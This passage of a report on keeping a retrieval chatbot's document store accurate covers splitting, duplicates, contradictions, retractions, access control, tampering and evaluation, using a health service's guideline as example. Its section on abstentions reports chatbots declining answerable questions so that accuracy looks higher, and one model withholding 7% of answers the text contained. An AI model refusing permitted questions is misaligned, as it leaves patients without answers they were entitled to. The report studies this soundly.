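The DSK warns that a chain of if-then conditions may be split across passages, and the retriever could then find only part of it. It advises operators to make each passage a complete unit of meaning as far as possible, and to remove headers, footers and page numbers before splitting. Sayyad likewise warns that a table of settings may be separated from the paragraph that explains when the table doesn't apply.

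To keep a rule with its exception, operators can split documents at headings, have a language model choose the breaks by meaning, or store a link that brings in the exception whenever the retriever finds the rule. Larger passages also keep more exceptions with their rules, but they bring in more irrelevant text. Perhaps the most reliable fix is to edit the document so that the rule and its exception are in the same sentence. "Patients with no history of high triglycerides may eat before the test" stays intact wherever the document is split between sentences. After each revision, an editor can search the passages for words such as "unless" and "except" and check that the rule is in the same passage.

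### Duplicates and contradictions

If the store holds six copies of the leaflet, they can fill all five places in the search results and keep out the new guideline. Software can find exact copies easily because they have identical hashes. For near-copies, the NSA and its partners suggest methods such as fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in wording or format.

The old and new guidelines are also near-copies and may differ in a single sentence, so a program that merges near-copies automatically could discard the new edition. The program should compare the version labels first and leave uncertain cases to a person.

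Contradictions need more judgement. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a system that checks each new passage against the store and blocks it if the two conflict. Uploads go through a single queue, because two conflicting documents that arrived together could otherwise both pass. If a conflict appears only when someone asks a question, the system flags it and still answers.

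In the guideline case, this check would wrongly block the new edition because it conflicts with three documents already in the store, all of them out of date. A conflict should therefore trigger a message to the owners of the conflicting documents. Until they settle it, it is often safest to withdraw every passage on the subject and let the chatbot abstain.

Automatic detection also produces false alarms. *ConflictRAG* (2026) uses a classifier first and a language model only for selected cases, which cuts costs by 62% and detects conflicts with 90.8% accuracy. Suppose the system checks 10,000 pairs of passages, of which 100 conflict, and is equally accurate on conflicting and non-conflicting pairs. It would catch about 91 of the conflicts and raise about 911 false alarms, so only one alarm in eleven would be real. An operator would have to limit the checks to pairs that are likely to conflict,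 such as passages about the same test.

A written order of precedence settles many conflicts between documents in advance. For example, a current guideline could override a leaflet, and a newer edition could override an older one from the same body. When two documents have equal rank, someone has to decide between them. ULD's *RAG-Systeme* (2025), a set of slides from a German state's data protection authority, lists contradictions as an open question that may call for extra measures. The DSK adds that a model given contradictory documents may discard them and rely on what it learned in training.

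### Correction, replacement and deletion

To replace the guideline safely, the health service could follow these steps:

1. The guideline's owner uploads the new edition to a holding area, and a second person checks it.
2. Software lists the documents that quote the old edition. Staff also search for its wording, such as "twelve hours" or "only water", in case the list is incomplete.
3. The owners of the leaflet, the letter and the handbook correct or withdraw them.
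4. The service builds a new copy of the index with all four changes, runs its test questions and switches to the new copy.
5. Staff delete the old passages from every other place that holds them, including saved answers.

Switching all four documents at once avoids a period in which documents in the store conflict. Ring's staff work similarly, with separate stages for taking in content, evaluating it and promoting it to the live system. Mermer and colleagues also plan to build their index from numbered snapshots, which would let an operator go back to the previous snapshot if a change turned out to be wrong.

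Some systems cache answers to common questions, because reusing an answer is faster and cheaper than generating one. These saved answers are easy to forget, so patients could still receive the old instruction to fast after the service has corrected every document. The service can record which passages each saved answer was based on and delete the answer when any of them changes. But a new passage can make an old answer wrong even if none of those passages change, so clearing the whole cache after each update is safer.

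Commercial services can now copy changes into a store automatically. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base is now generally available* (2026) advertises automatic syncing from six kinds of source, including SharePoint and Google Drive. Syncing would bring in the corrected leaflet soon after its owner saved it, but it would copy a mistake just as quickly and wouldn't prompt anyone to correct the leaflet.

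Deleting superseded documents from the index is the simplest way to keep a patient chatbot from using them. The health service can keep an archive elsewhere, in case someone needs to know what advice it gave in 2022. If users need old versions within the system, as lawyers do, the system has to filter strictly by version instead.

When an archive is missing versions of a document, a system can make errors about exactly when something changed. After Stuhlmann and colleagues removed about three-quarters of the intermediate versions, the share of questions for which their system identified the exact version in which something changed fell from 82% to 20%. For 85% of questions, it could still identify the two remaining versions between which the change happened.

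### Retracted research

Journals retract articles that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously flawed, but copies of the original text remain in circulation, and language models rarely identify them as retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. Even when they were right, their reasons were often wrong. The store therefore has to label each article with its retraction status.

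One company's experience suggests that such labels help. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, as quoted by beSpacific, asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, none with a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, web searches and Retraction Watch, a manually maintained database. In an August test on the same papers, it cited only five. Reusing the papers may overstate how well Consensus handles other retractions.

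A stricter test gave worse results. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled eight of the articles correctly, and Consensus handled none fully correctly.

Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* identifies uploaded files as another weak point. A PDF saved before an article was retracted contains no notice of the retraction. To catch these retractions, an operator can store each article's permanent identifier and regularly check it against retraction databases. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from MSK Library at a New York cancer centre, advises checking more than one database.

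Retractions also affect documents that rely on the article. If a journal retracts a trial that the cholesterol guideline cites, the guideline's owner has to decide whether the recommendation still stands. The same record of which documents quote others would show which owners to ask.

### Finding and filling gaps

The chatbot may abstain because the store lacks a document. NIST recommends evaluating the problems that users report and looking for cases where the model fails. The health service could group each month's unanswered questions by subject and address the largest groups first.

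A chatbot can fail to answer a question even when the store contains the answer. In the Japanese cancer experiment, GPT-4 sometimes abstained when the answer was in the cancer centre's pages. Someone should therefore search the store by hand before commissioning a new leaflet. The log of unanswered questions also omits gaps where the chatbot guessed, since models often answer from insufficient text. Reviewing complaints and a sample of answered questions helps to find those gaps.

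The next decision is which gaps to fill first. If the model may also use its parametric knowledge, the gain from a new document is roughly

number of questions × (accuracy with the document − accuracy without it)

To estimate the second accuracy, the operator puts the questions to the model with no documents and has a person mark the answers. With invented figures:

| Question | Asked per month | Right without → with a document | Extra right answers |
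|---|---|---|---|
| What is LDL cholesterol? | 200 | 95% → 97% | 4 |
| Does the blood-test clinic open on bank holidays? | 60 | 5% → 95% | 54 |
| Can a parent see a sixteen-year-old's results? | 15 | 40% → 90% | 7.5 |

The clinic's opening hours rank first, although patients ask about LDL more than three times as often. The question about a parent might deserve priority over both, because a wrong answer breaches a teenager's confidentiality. An operator can account for this by multiplying each value in the last column by the harm a wrong answer would cause.

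The ranking changes if the chatbot may use only its documents. It then abstains on all 200 questions about LDL, and a short leaflet would let it answer them. The operator should also repeat the measurement after changing models, since a new model may answer more questions correctly without documents.

Old support requests can supply drafts of new documents. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *KnowledgeForge* describes software that groups past IT support tickets by theme and has a language model write an article on each theme, with symptoms, causes and steps to fix the problem. These drafts should go through the same admission checks as any other document, because otherwise the chatbot could cite a model's mistake as a source.

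### Personal data and access rights

A store may hold personal data such as names, health details or staff telephone numbers. The DSK advises operators to remove or anonymise any that the system doesn't need. Under EU data protection law, people can ask an operator to correct or delete data about them. In a RAG system, these rights apply to both the original documents and the database of embeddings, where staff can find and delete individual entries. Deleting data from the language model itself is still largely an unsolved problem.

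A database can also restrict who searches which documents, whereas a model can't reliably keep part of its parametric knowledge from some users. The system should apply these restrictions before it gives passages to the model, since the model may repeat anything in its prompt. If the receptionists' handbook contains door codes, the patient chatbot shouldn't be able to retrieve it. *AI in a nutshell 1*, from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), states that strict separation between groups of users prevents internal information from reaching other people who use the same model.

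Access rights also change, so when a nurse moves to another department or someone marks a file as confidential, the index has to be updated along with the original folder. Mermer and colleagues would also remove passwords, computer names and similar details before indexing, because people on shift don't need them.

Some risks remain even with good access controls. The DSK warns that a model may combine personal data from a document with data about the same person from its training, and that the answer may not show this.

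### Guarding against tampering

Anyone who can change the store can change the answers, and the *ShieldRAG* test showed that a small amount of planted text can be enough. The main defence is to limit who can write to the store. Most staff only need to read it, and the person who submits a document shouldn't also approve it.

The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever makes a change sign it digitally, and that the system record every change in a log that nobody can edit. If the chatbot starts giving strange advice about insulin, the health service can find out which passage changed, when and under whose name. Labels need the same protection as text, because a false "in force" date could bring an old guideline back into use even if its text is unchanged. Signatures don't prevent an authorised person from making a bad change.

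Web pages need repeated checks because an address can expire and pass to a new owner, who can replace the page that a curator approved. The agencies advise comparing hashes at each check and reviewing or removing any page that has changed.

They also suggest that gradual changes in a system's performance usually come from ordinary drift, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. A legitimate guideline revision can also change performance abruptly, so an abrupt change alone is weak evidence of an attack. It is much more suspicious when the log has no matching entry.

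A permanent log can conflict with the duty to delete personal data. The NSA and its partners accept that operators may need to delete old material. Operators can reduce the conflict by logging only a file's identifier, its hash and the person who changed it, rather than its text.

### The cost of upkeep

Adding a document usually takes little computing. In Stuhlmann and colleagues' system, each new version of a document used 5,200 to 5,700 tokens of language-model processing, about as much as a few long answers. A more general method, which extracts every entity and relationship from the text, used 135,000 to 175,000. Kim and Singh report that Ring cut the cost of adding each new region by 21% by no longer setting up separate infrastructure for it. None of these figures include the work of the people who read and correct documents.

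Reliable figures for staff time are scarce, but an operator can estimate its own. Suppose the health service has 1,200 documents and reviews each one every year. At 40 minutes per review, that takes 800 hours. If a tenth of the documents change each year, each change affects three other documents, and correcting each changed or affected document takes an hour, that adds 480 hours. The total of 1,280 hours is more than three-quarters of a full-time job.

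The service could reduce this by reviewing drug doses twice a year and parking instructions every two years. It could also remove 300 general explanations that the model already gives correctly. This would save 200 hours of reviews a year, but patients would lose a source they could check.

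## How to test whether the store still works

Reviewing documents takes staff time whether or not it improves the answers. To find out whether it does, an operator has to ask the whole system questions, grade its answers and trace the wrong ones to their causes.

### Tracing 100 failed answers

Suppose the health service marks a large batch of its chatbot's answers. It finds 100 that are wrong, or that abstain although the store has an answer. For each one, a reviewer asks four questions in order and stops at the first "no":

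1. Does any passage in the store answer the patient's question?
2. Did the retriever return that passage?
3. Did the model follow it?
4. Is the passage true today?

With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Where the answer failed | Answers | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the store | 22 | The chatbot guessed the clinic's bank holiday hours | Add the hours, and tell the model to abstain when the passages lack an answer |
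| Not returned | 31 | The guideline says "lipid profile" and the patient wrote "cholesterol test" | Reword or re-split the passage, or improve the search |
| Not followed | 19 | The model left out the exception for high triglycerides | Change the instructions or the model |
| Not true today | 24 | The model repeated the old fasting rule | Correct or delete the document |
| Passed all four | 4 | The chatbot was right and the answer key was wrong | Correct the key |

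A better model would fix at most 19 of these failures, and a better retriever at most 31. Fixing one fault will sometimes expose another. For example, if the service deletes the old fasting leaflet but the retriever still misses the new guideline, the same question will fail again at an earlier stage.

The reviewer can answer the first three questions from the store and the system's logs, but the fourth requires an outside source. A groundedness score doesn't cover the fourth, and it can also miss a retrieval fault. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a system that screens for breaches of environmental law, warns that a report citing the wrong permit condition can still count as faithful.

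Other researchers have automated similar checks. *RAGExplorer* (2026) runs them in a fixed order and assigns each wrong answer one main cause. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) includes two causes that the four questions don't separate: a search agent that looks for the wrong thing, and a correct answer that fails only because of its format.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sorting errors by stage leads to useful repairs. The system answered 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine and got 832 wrong. Software attributed 239 of the errors to how the documents were split, 262 to retrieval, 59 to re-ranking and 272 to the model. The researchers then split documents at sentence boundaries instead of fixed lengths, and gave the model more passages. Errors from the three earlier stages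 fell from 560 to 246, while errors by the model rose slightly, from 272 to 288. Accuracy rose from 73% to 83%.

But the software's labels are only a rough guide. On 377 errors that people also sorted, it chose the same stage as they did 57.8% of the time. It attributed too many errors to the model, including 40 of the 161 that people traced to retrieval. A hundred failures are few enough for a person to sort by hand.

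Leung and colleagues left out faults in the documents themselves, so their method has no equivalent of the fourth question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which reviews more than 150 papers on RAG failures, finds that stores in working systems often lack needed documents. Standard tests almost never cover this problem because they are written on the assumption that the store contains the answer. An operator therefore needs its own test set.

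### A standing test set

A standing test set is a fixed list of questions that the operator runs before and after every change. It needs several kinds of question, because a chatbot can improve on one kind while getting worse on another:

| Kind | Example | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Where do I go for a blood test? | Answer correctly |
| Recently changed | Can I have breakfast before my cholesterol test? | Give the current rule |
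| Not in the store | Does the next region offer weekend tests? | Abstain |
| Contested | Should the law allow assisted dying? | Present the positions by the operator's chosen standard of neutrality |
| Harmful | A request for help with poisoning a relative | Refuse |

The ordinary questions should come from the logs, in patients' own words. If staff write them while looking at the leaflets, they will tend to use the leaflets' vocabulary, which makes retrieval look better than it is.

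The answer key should include both the old and new answers to questions whose answers recently changed. A grader can then tell an outdated answer from other mistakes, and the two need different repairs.

The test set should also include questions that the store covers only in part. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote 30 test cases in which a user asks three things at once and the supplied text covers one, two or all of them. When the text didn't cover a part, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about it 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 90% of the time. Adding a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the text, and to say when the text had no answer, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. But Llama then also withheld 7% of the answers that the text did contain, which a test set of only unanswerable questions would not have revealed.

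A contested question has no single right answer, so its answer key should list the positions and facts that a good answer includes, and people should judge the answer as a whole. Some of the harmful requests should have answers in the store, since otherwise the chatbot may pass just by abstaining. People should also check a sample of the verdicts on these requests, because automated safety judges often disagree.

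### A dated and partly independent answer key

Every answer in the key needs a source, the date someone last confirmed it and a date for the next check. Suppose the set has 300 ordinary questions and the correct answers to 15 of them change within a year. If nobody updates the key, a chatbot with a perfectly maintained store scores 95%, because its 15 updated answers are marked wrong, while one with last year's store scores 100%.

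The key should also be partly independent of the store, to avoid the circularity of several medical experiments. For some of the questions, a clinician could write the answers from current national guidance without looking at the service's leaflets. If the clinician's answer and the store disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong, and may discover an outdated leaflet before a patient asks about it.

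The check can't be completely independent of the health service, because the service is the authority on its own opening hours and confidentiality rules. But calling the clinic is still a better check than reading the page the chatbot uses.

It also helps to hide some of the test questions from the people who tune the system. Otherwise, they may fix the answers to the questions they have seen without fixing the answers to similar ones.

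### What a clean result proves

If the chatbot's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher error rate would produce a clean run less than once in twenty tries. Solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

The operator needs 300 error-free answers to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. Thirty error-free answers support only a rate below about 10%. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of answers checked, so the operator then needs about 475 answers to support the 1% claim.

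The rule applies separately to each kind of question. If 60 of the 300 test questions are harmful requests, the test can show, at best, that the chatbot gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of such requests. The rule also assumes that the questions are a random sample of those the operator cares about. Ten questions in thirty wordings each are not 300 independent tests, because a missing leaflet would cause all thirty versions of a question to fail.

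### Comparing the same questions before and after a change

Suppose the service changes how it splits documents and runs its 300 ordinary questions before and after the change. Correct answers rise from 240 (80%) to 252 (84%). If these results came from separate sets of questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

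Because the questions are the same, the operator can make a paired comparison, which looks only at the answers that changed:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 234 | 6 |
| Wrong before | 18 | 42 |

Of the 24 answers that changed, 18 improved and 6 got worse. If the new splitting made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least this uneven would then occur only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Someone should still read the six new errors. If they all concern insulin doses, the service shouldn't keep the change, even though more answers improved than got worse.

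Models can also give different answers to the same question for no apparent reason. Mohammadi ran a model at its least random setting and got the same verdicts on one case in nine of ten runs, but six days later got the opposite answer in all three runs. The operator should therefore run the old and new versions on the same day and ask each question several times. The repeats show how much an answer varies, but 300 questions asked five times still count as only 300 questions.

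### Abstentions that look like accuracy

A more cautious chatbot can appear more accurate while helping fewer people. Suppose a change has these effects on the 300 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 240 | 45 | 15 | 84% |
| After | 210 | 20 | 70 | 91% |

An operator who reports only the last column will report a gain of seven points, although the new version answered 30 fewer questions correctly. The change may still be worth making, because the new version also gave 25 fewer wrong answers. Under the scoring used for the cancer chatbots, it scores higher than the old version when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above 30/25, or 1.2.

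The share of all questions answered correctly can mislead in the other direction. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) compared small models on questions that require two Wikipedia articles. With the same retriever, Apertus 8B and Qwen3.5 9B both answered 26.0% of the questions correctly. But Apertus abstained on 3.8% and Qwen on 48.9%, so Apertus was wrong on about 70% and Qwen on about 25%. The retriever found both articles for only 15% of the questions, and when it failed, Qwen usually abstained while Apertus almost always answered.

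The safest practice is to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. The abstention count may still be off if software produces it. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), an automated grader's labels matched a person's on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the other 16, the grader labeled the response an abstention and the person did not.

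### How well automated graders agree with people

Marking hundreds of answers by hand after every change is slow, so many operators have a language model check groundedness. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison here between a model and trained human assessors. GPT-4o and the assessors each judged whether cited passages supported 6,742 sentences fully, partly or not at all, and their judgments matched 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, rating 18% of the sentences as unsupported, compared with 35% for the assessors. On other topics, where assessors could see GPT-4o's judgment before making their own, agreement was 72%, perhaps partly because that judgment influenced them.

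Newer graders don't always agree with people much better than older ones do. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 gave the chatbot's answers almost the same average groundedness score as people did, but agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness. Disagreements on individual answers can cancel out in the average. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found higher agreement on a simpler yes-or-no task, between 80% and 90% with one annotator, depending on the grader. GPT-5.2 was sometimes stricter than that annotator, so graders aren't always more lenient than people.

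A different approach is to plant known errors. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered one fact in each of a set of passages, for instance changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and had models answer from the altered text. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answers against the original passages. They caught 84.6% of the errors in answers that gave only the false version of the fact, but 66.7% in answers that gave both the true and the false versions. This weakness matters when a store holds two editions of a guideline, because the chatbot may mention both rules. The graders were not noticeably more lenient toward errors in answers from their own model.

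RAGAS, a software library that scores groundedness claim by claim, did much worse in *The Deterministic Horizon*. At the chosen cut-off, it flagged only 36.8% of 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful to their documents.

Several kinds of mistake recur:

- Graders overlook small exaggerations. Mohammadi gives the example of a text stating that many job sites prohibit bots, which a model shortened to a flat "no". This was also where the human marker and the graders disagreed most.
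- GPT-4o sometimes missed an unsupported claim at the end of a sentence, or confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", according to Thakur and colleagues.
- The small models that many companies use for quick checks struggle with "latest", "none" and "many", as Kenthapadi and colleagues point out. A patient's "latest" blood pressure can be checked only by comparing dates.
- RAGAS penalizes honest abstention. In Mohammadi's test, it treated "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim, and it gave none of 20 answers a perfect score, although five had no unsupported claims.

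Human verdicts can be wrong too. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, an independent person re-marked 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o more often. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle of a passage, and others may have relied on what they already knew. *Averaging Bias* (2026) also documents sentences that people had marked as faithful despite an unsupported detail.

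### Using a grader despite its errors

Automated graders are more dependable for comparing systems than for judging single answers. In Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues' *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), an automated grader ranked whole systems in much the same order as human assessors, but its scores for individual questions were scattered. An operator can therefore use one to look for trends across hundreds of answers, but should be more careful about letting it block a single answer.

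Small differences between versions may still depend on the grader. Mohammadi found that Haiku beat Llama by 10 percentage points when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, but the difference disappeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers. An operator who replaces the grader should have the new one regrade the old answers, because otherwise the old and new scores can't be compared.

Graders work better when they are given annotated examples or marking instructions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on four datasets using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passing faithful answers and catching unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. No method averaged more than 78%. On the hardest dataset, the best language-model grader's score rose from 69% to 84% when it was given other summaries of the same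 article with people's notes on the errors. Several of the researchers worked for Vectara, which runs a public ranking based on its own grader. In *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process audio, the largest improvement came from written marking instructions for each question.

Both aids suit a standing test set, where the questions stay the same, and so do reference answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Opus 4.7 compare answers with a reference, and it agreed with two human markers 95% and 96% of the time. This comparison is easier than checking groundedness, and it also tests whether the answer matches the current rule, provided the reference is up to date.

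The operator can correct for a grader's known errors by having people mark a few hundred of the same answers. If the grader flags a share s of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

true error rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose an automated checker flags 12% of answers, catches 85% of bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The estimated share of bad answers is then (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05), or about 9%. Von Däniken and colleagues offer a fuller statistical model that combines a few human verdicts with many automated ones and accounts for the uncertainty in both.

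Missed errors also weaken the 3/n rule, because an answer that the grader passes may still contain an error. The limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s), where s is the share of errors the grader catches. To support an error rate below 1%, a grader that catches 85% of errors has to pass about 353 answers in a row, and one that catches 36.8% has to pass about 815.

### Sampling live answers

A standing test set can't include questions that nobody has thought of, so the operator also needs to check real answers. The operator should log each question with the passages returned, the answer, and the versions of the index and the model. Without the passages, a reviewer can't tell a retrieval fault from a model fault. Patients' questions may contain health details, so the service should remove names from the log and delete entries after a set period.

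The operator needs a random sample to estimate the error rate, and can check complaints and high-risk subjects more heavily. But it shouldn't simply pool the results. Suppose 2% of questions concern drug doses, and staff check 50 answers on doses and 50 on everything else. They find five errors among the first 50 and one among the rest. The pooled rate is 6%, but weighting each group by its share of all questions gives

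0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 2% ≈ 2.2%

Some warning signs can be spotted without marking answers. Kenthapadi and colleagues suggest watching for shifts in the questions or answers and combining these signals with users' feedback. A sudden rise in abstentions may mean that an update removed a document, or only that patients are asking about a new vaccine. Running the standing set again helps to tell these apart, because if its results are unchanged, the rise probably comes from a change in patients' questions.

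Live sampling is slow to detect a moderate decline in accuracy. Suppose 4% of answers are normally wrong, staff mark 100 random answers a week, and nine or more errors trigger an alarm. The alarm will go off by chance about once a year. If the error rate doubles to 8%, the alarm has only a 41% chance of going off in any one week. The standing test should therefore catch most faults before a change reaches patients.

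### When to undo a change

Before releasing a change, the operator should write down which results would make it go back. Otherwise the people who made the change will be tempted to explain bad results away. The health service might undo a change if any of these happens:

- The new version gives a dangerous answer, such as a wrong insulin dose, to a question that the old version answered correctly.
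- The paired comparison shows clearly more new errors than repairs.
- The abstention rate on answerable questions rises above an agreed limit.
- The live sample sets off the alarm and a second sample confirms it.

One dangerous answer is enough reason to go back to the previous version of the store. It is weak evidence about the overall rate of dangerous answers, but using the older version for a day usually does much less harm than repeating the error.

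Restoring the previous index is simple if the service has kept it and changed only the software, such as the way it splits documents. A change of content is harder to undo. If the service restores the index from before the fasting rule changed, the chatbot will again tell patients to skip breakfast. It is better to withdraw the passages on fasting until staff have repaired them.

The operator should then run the standing set again. If the errors persist with the old index, something other than the index change caused them, perhaps an update the supplier made to the model on the same day.
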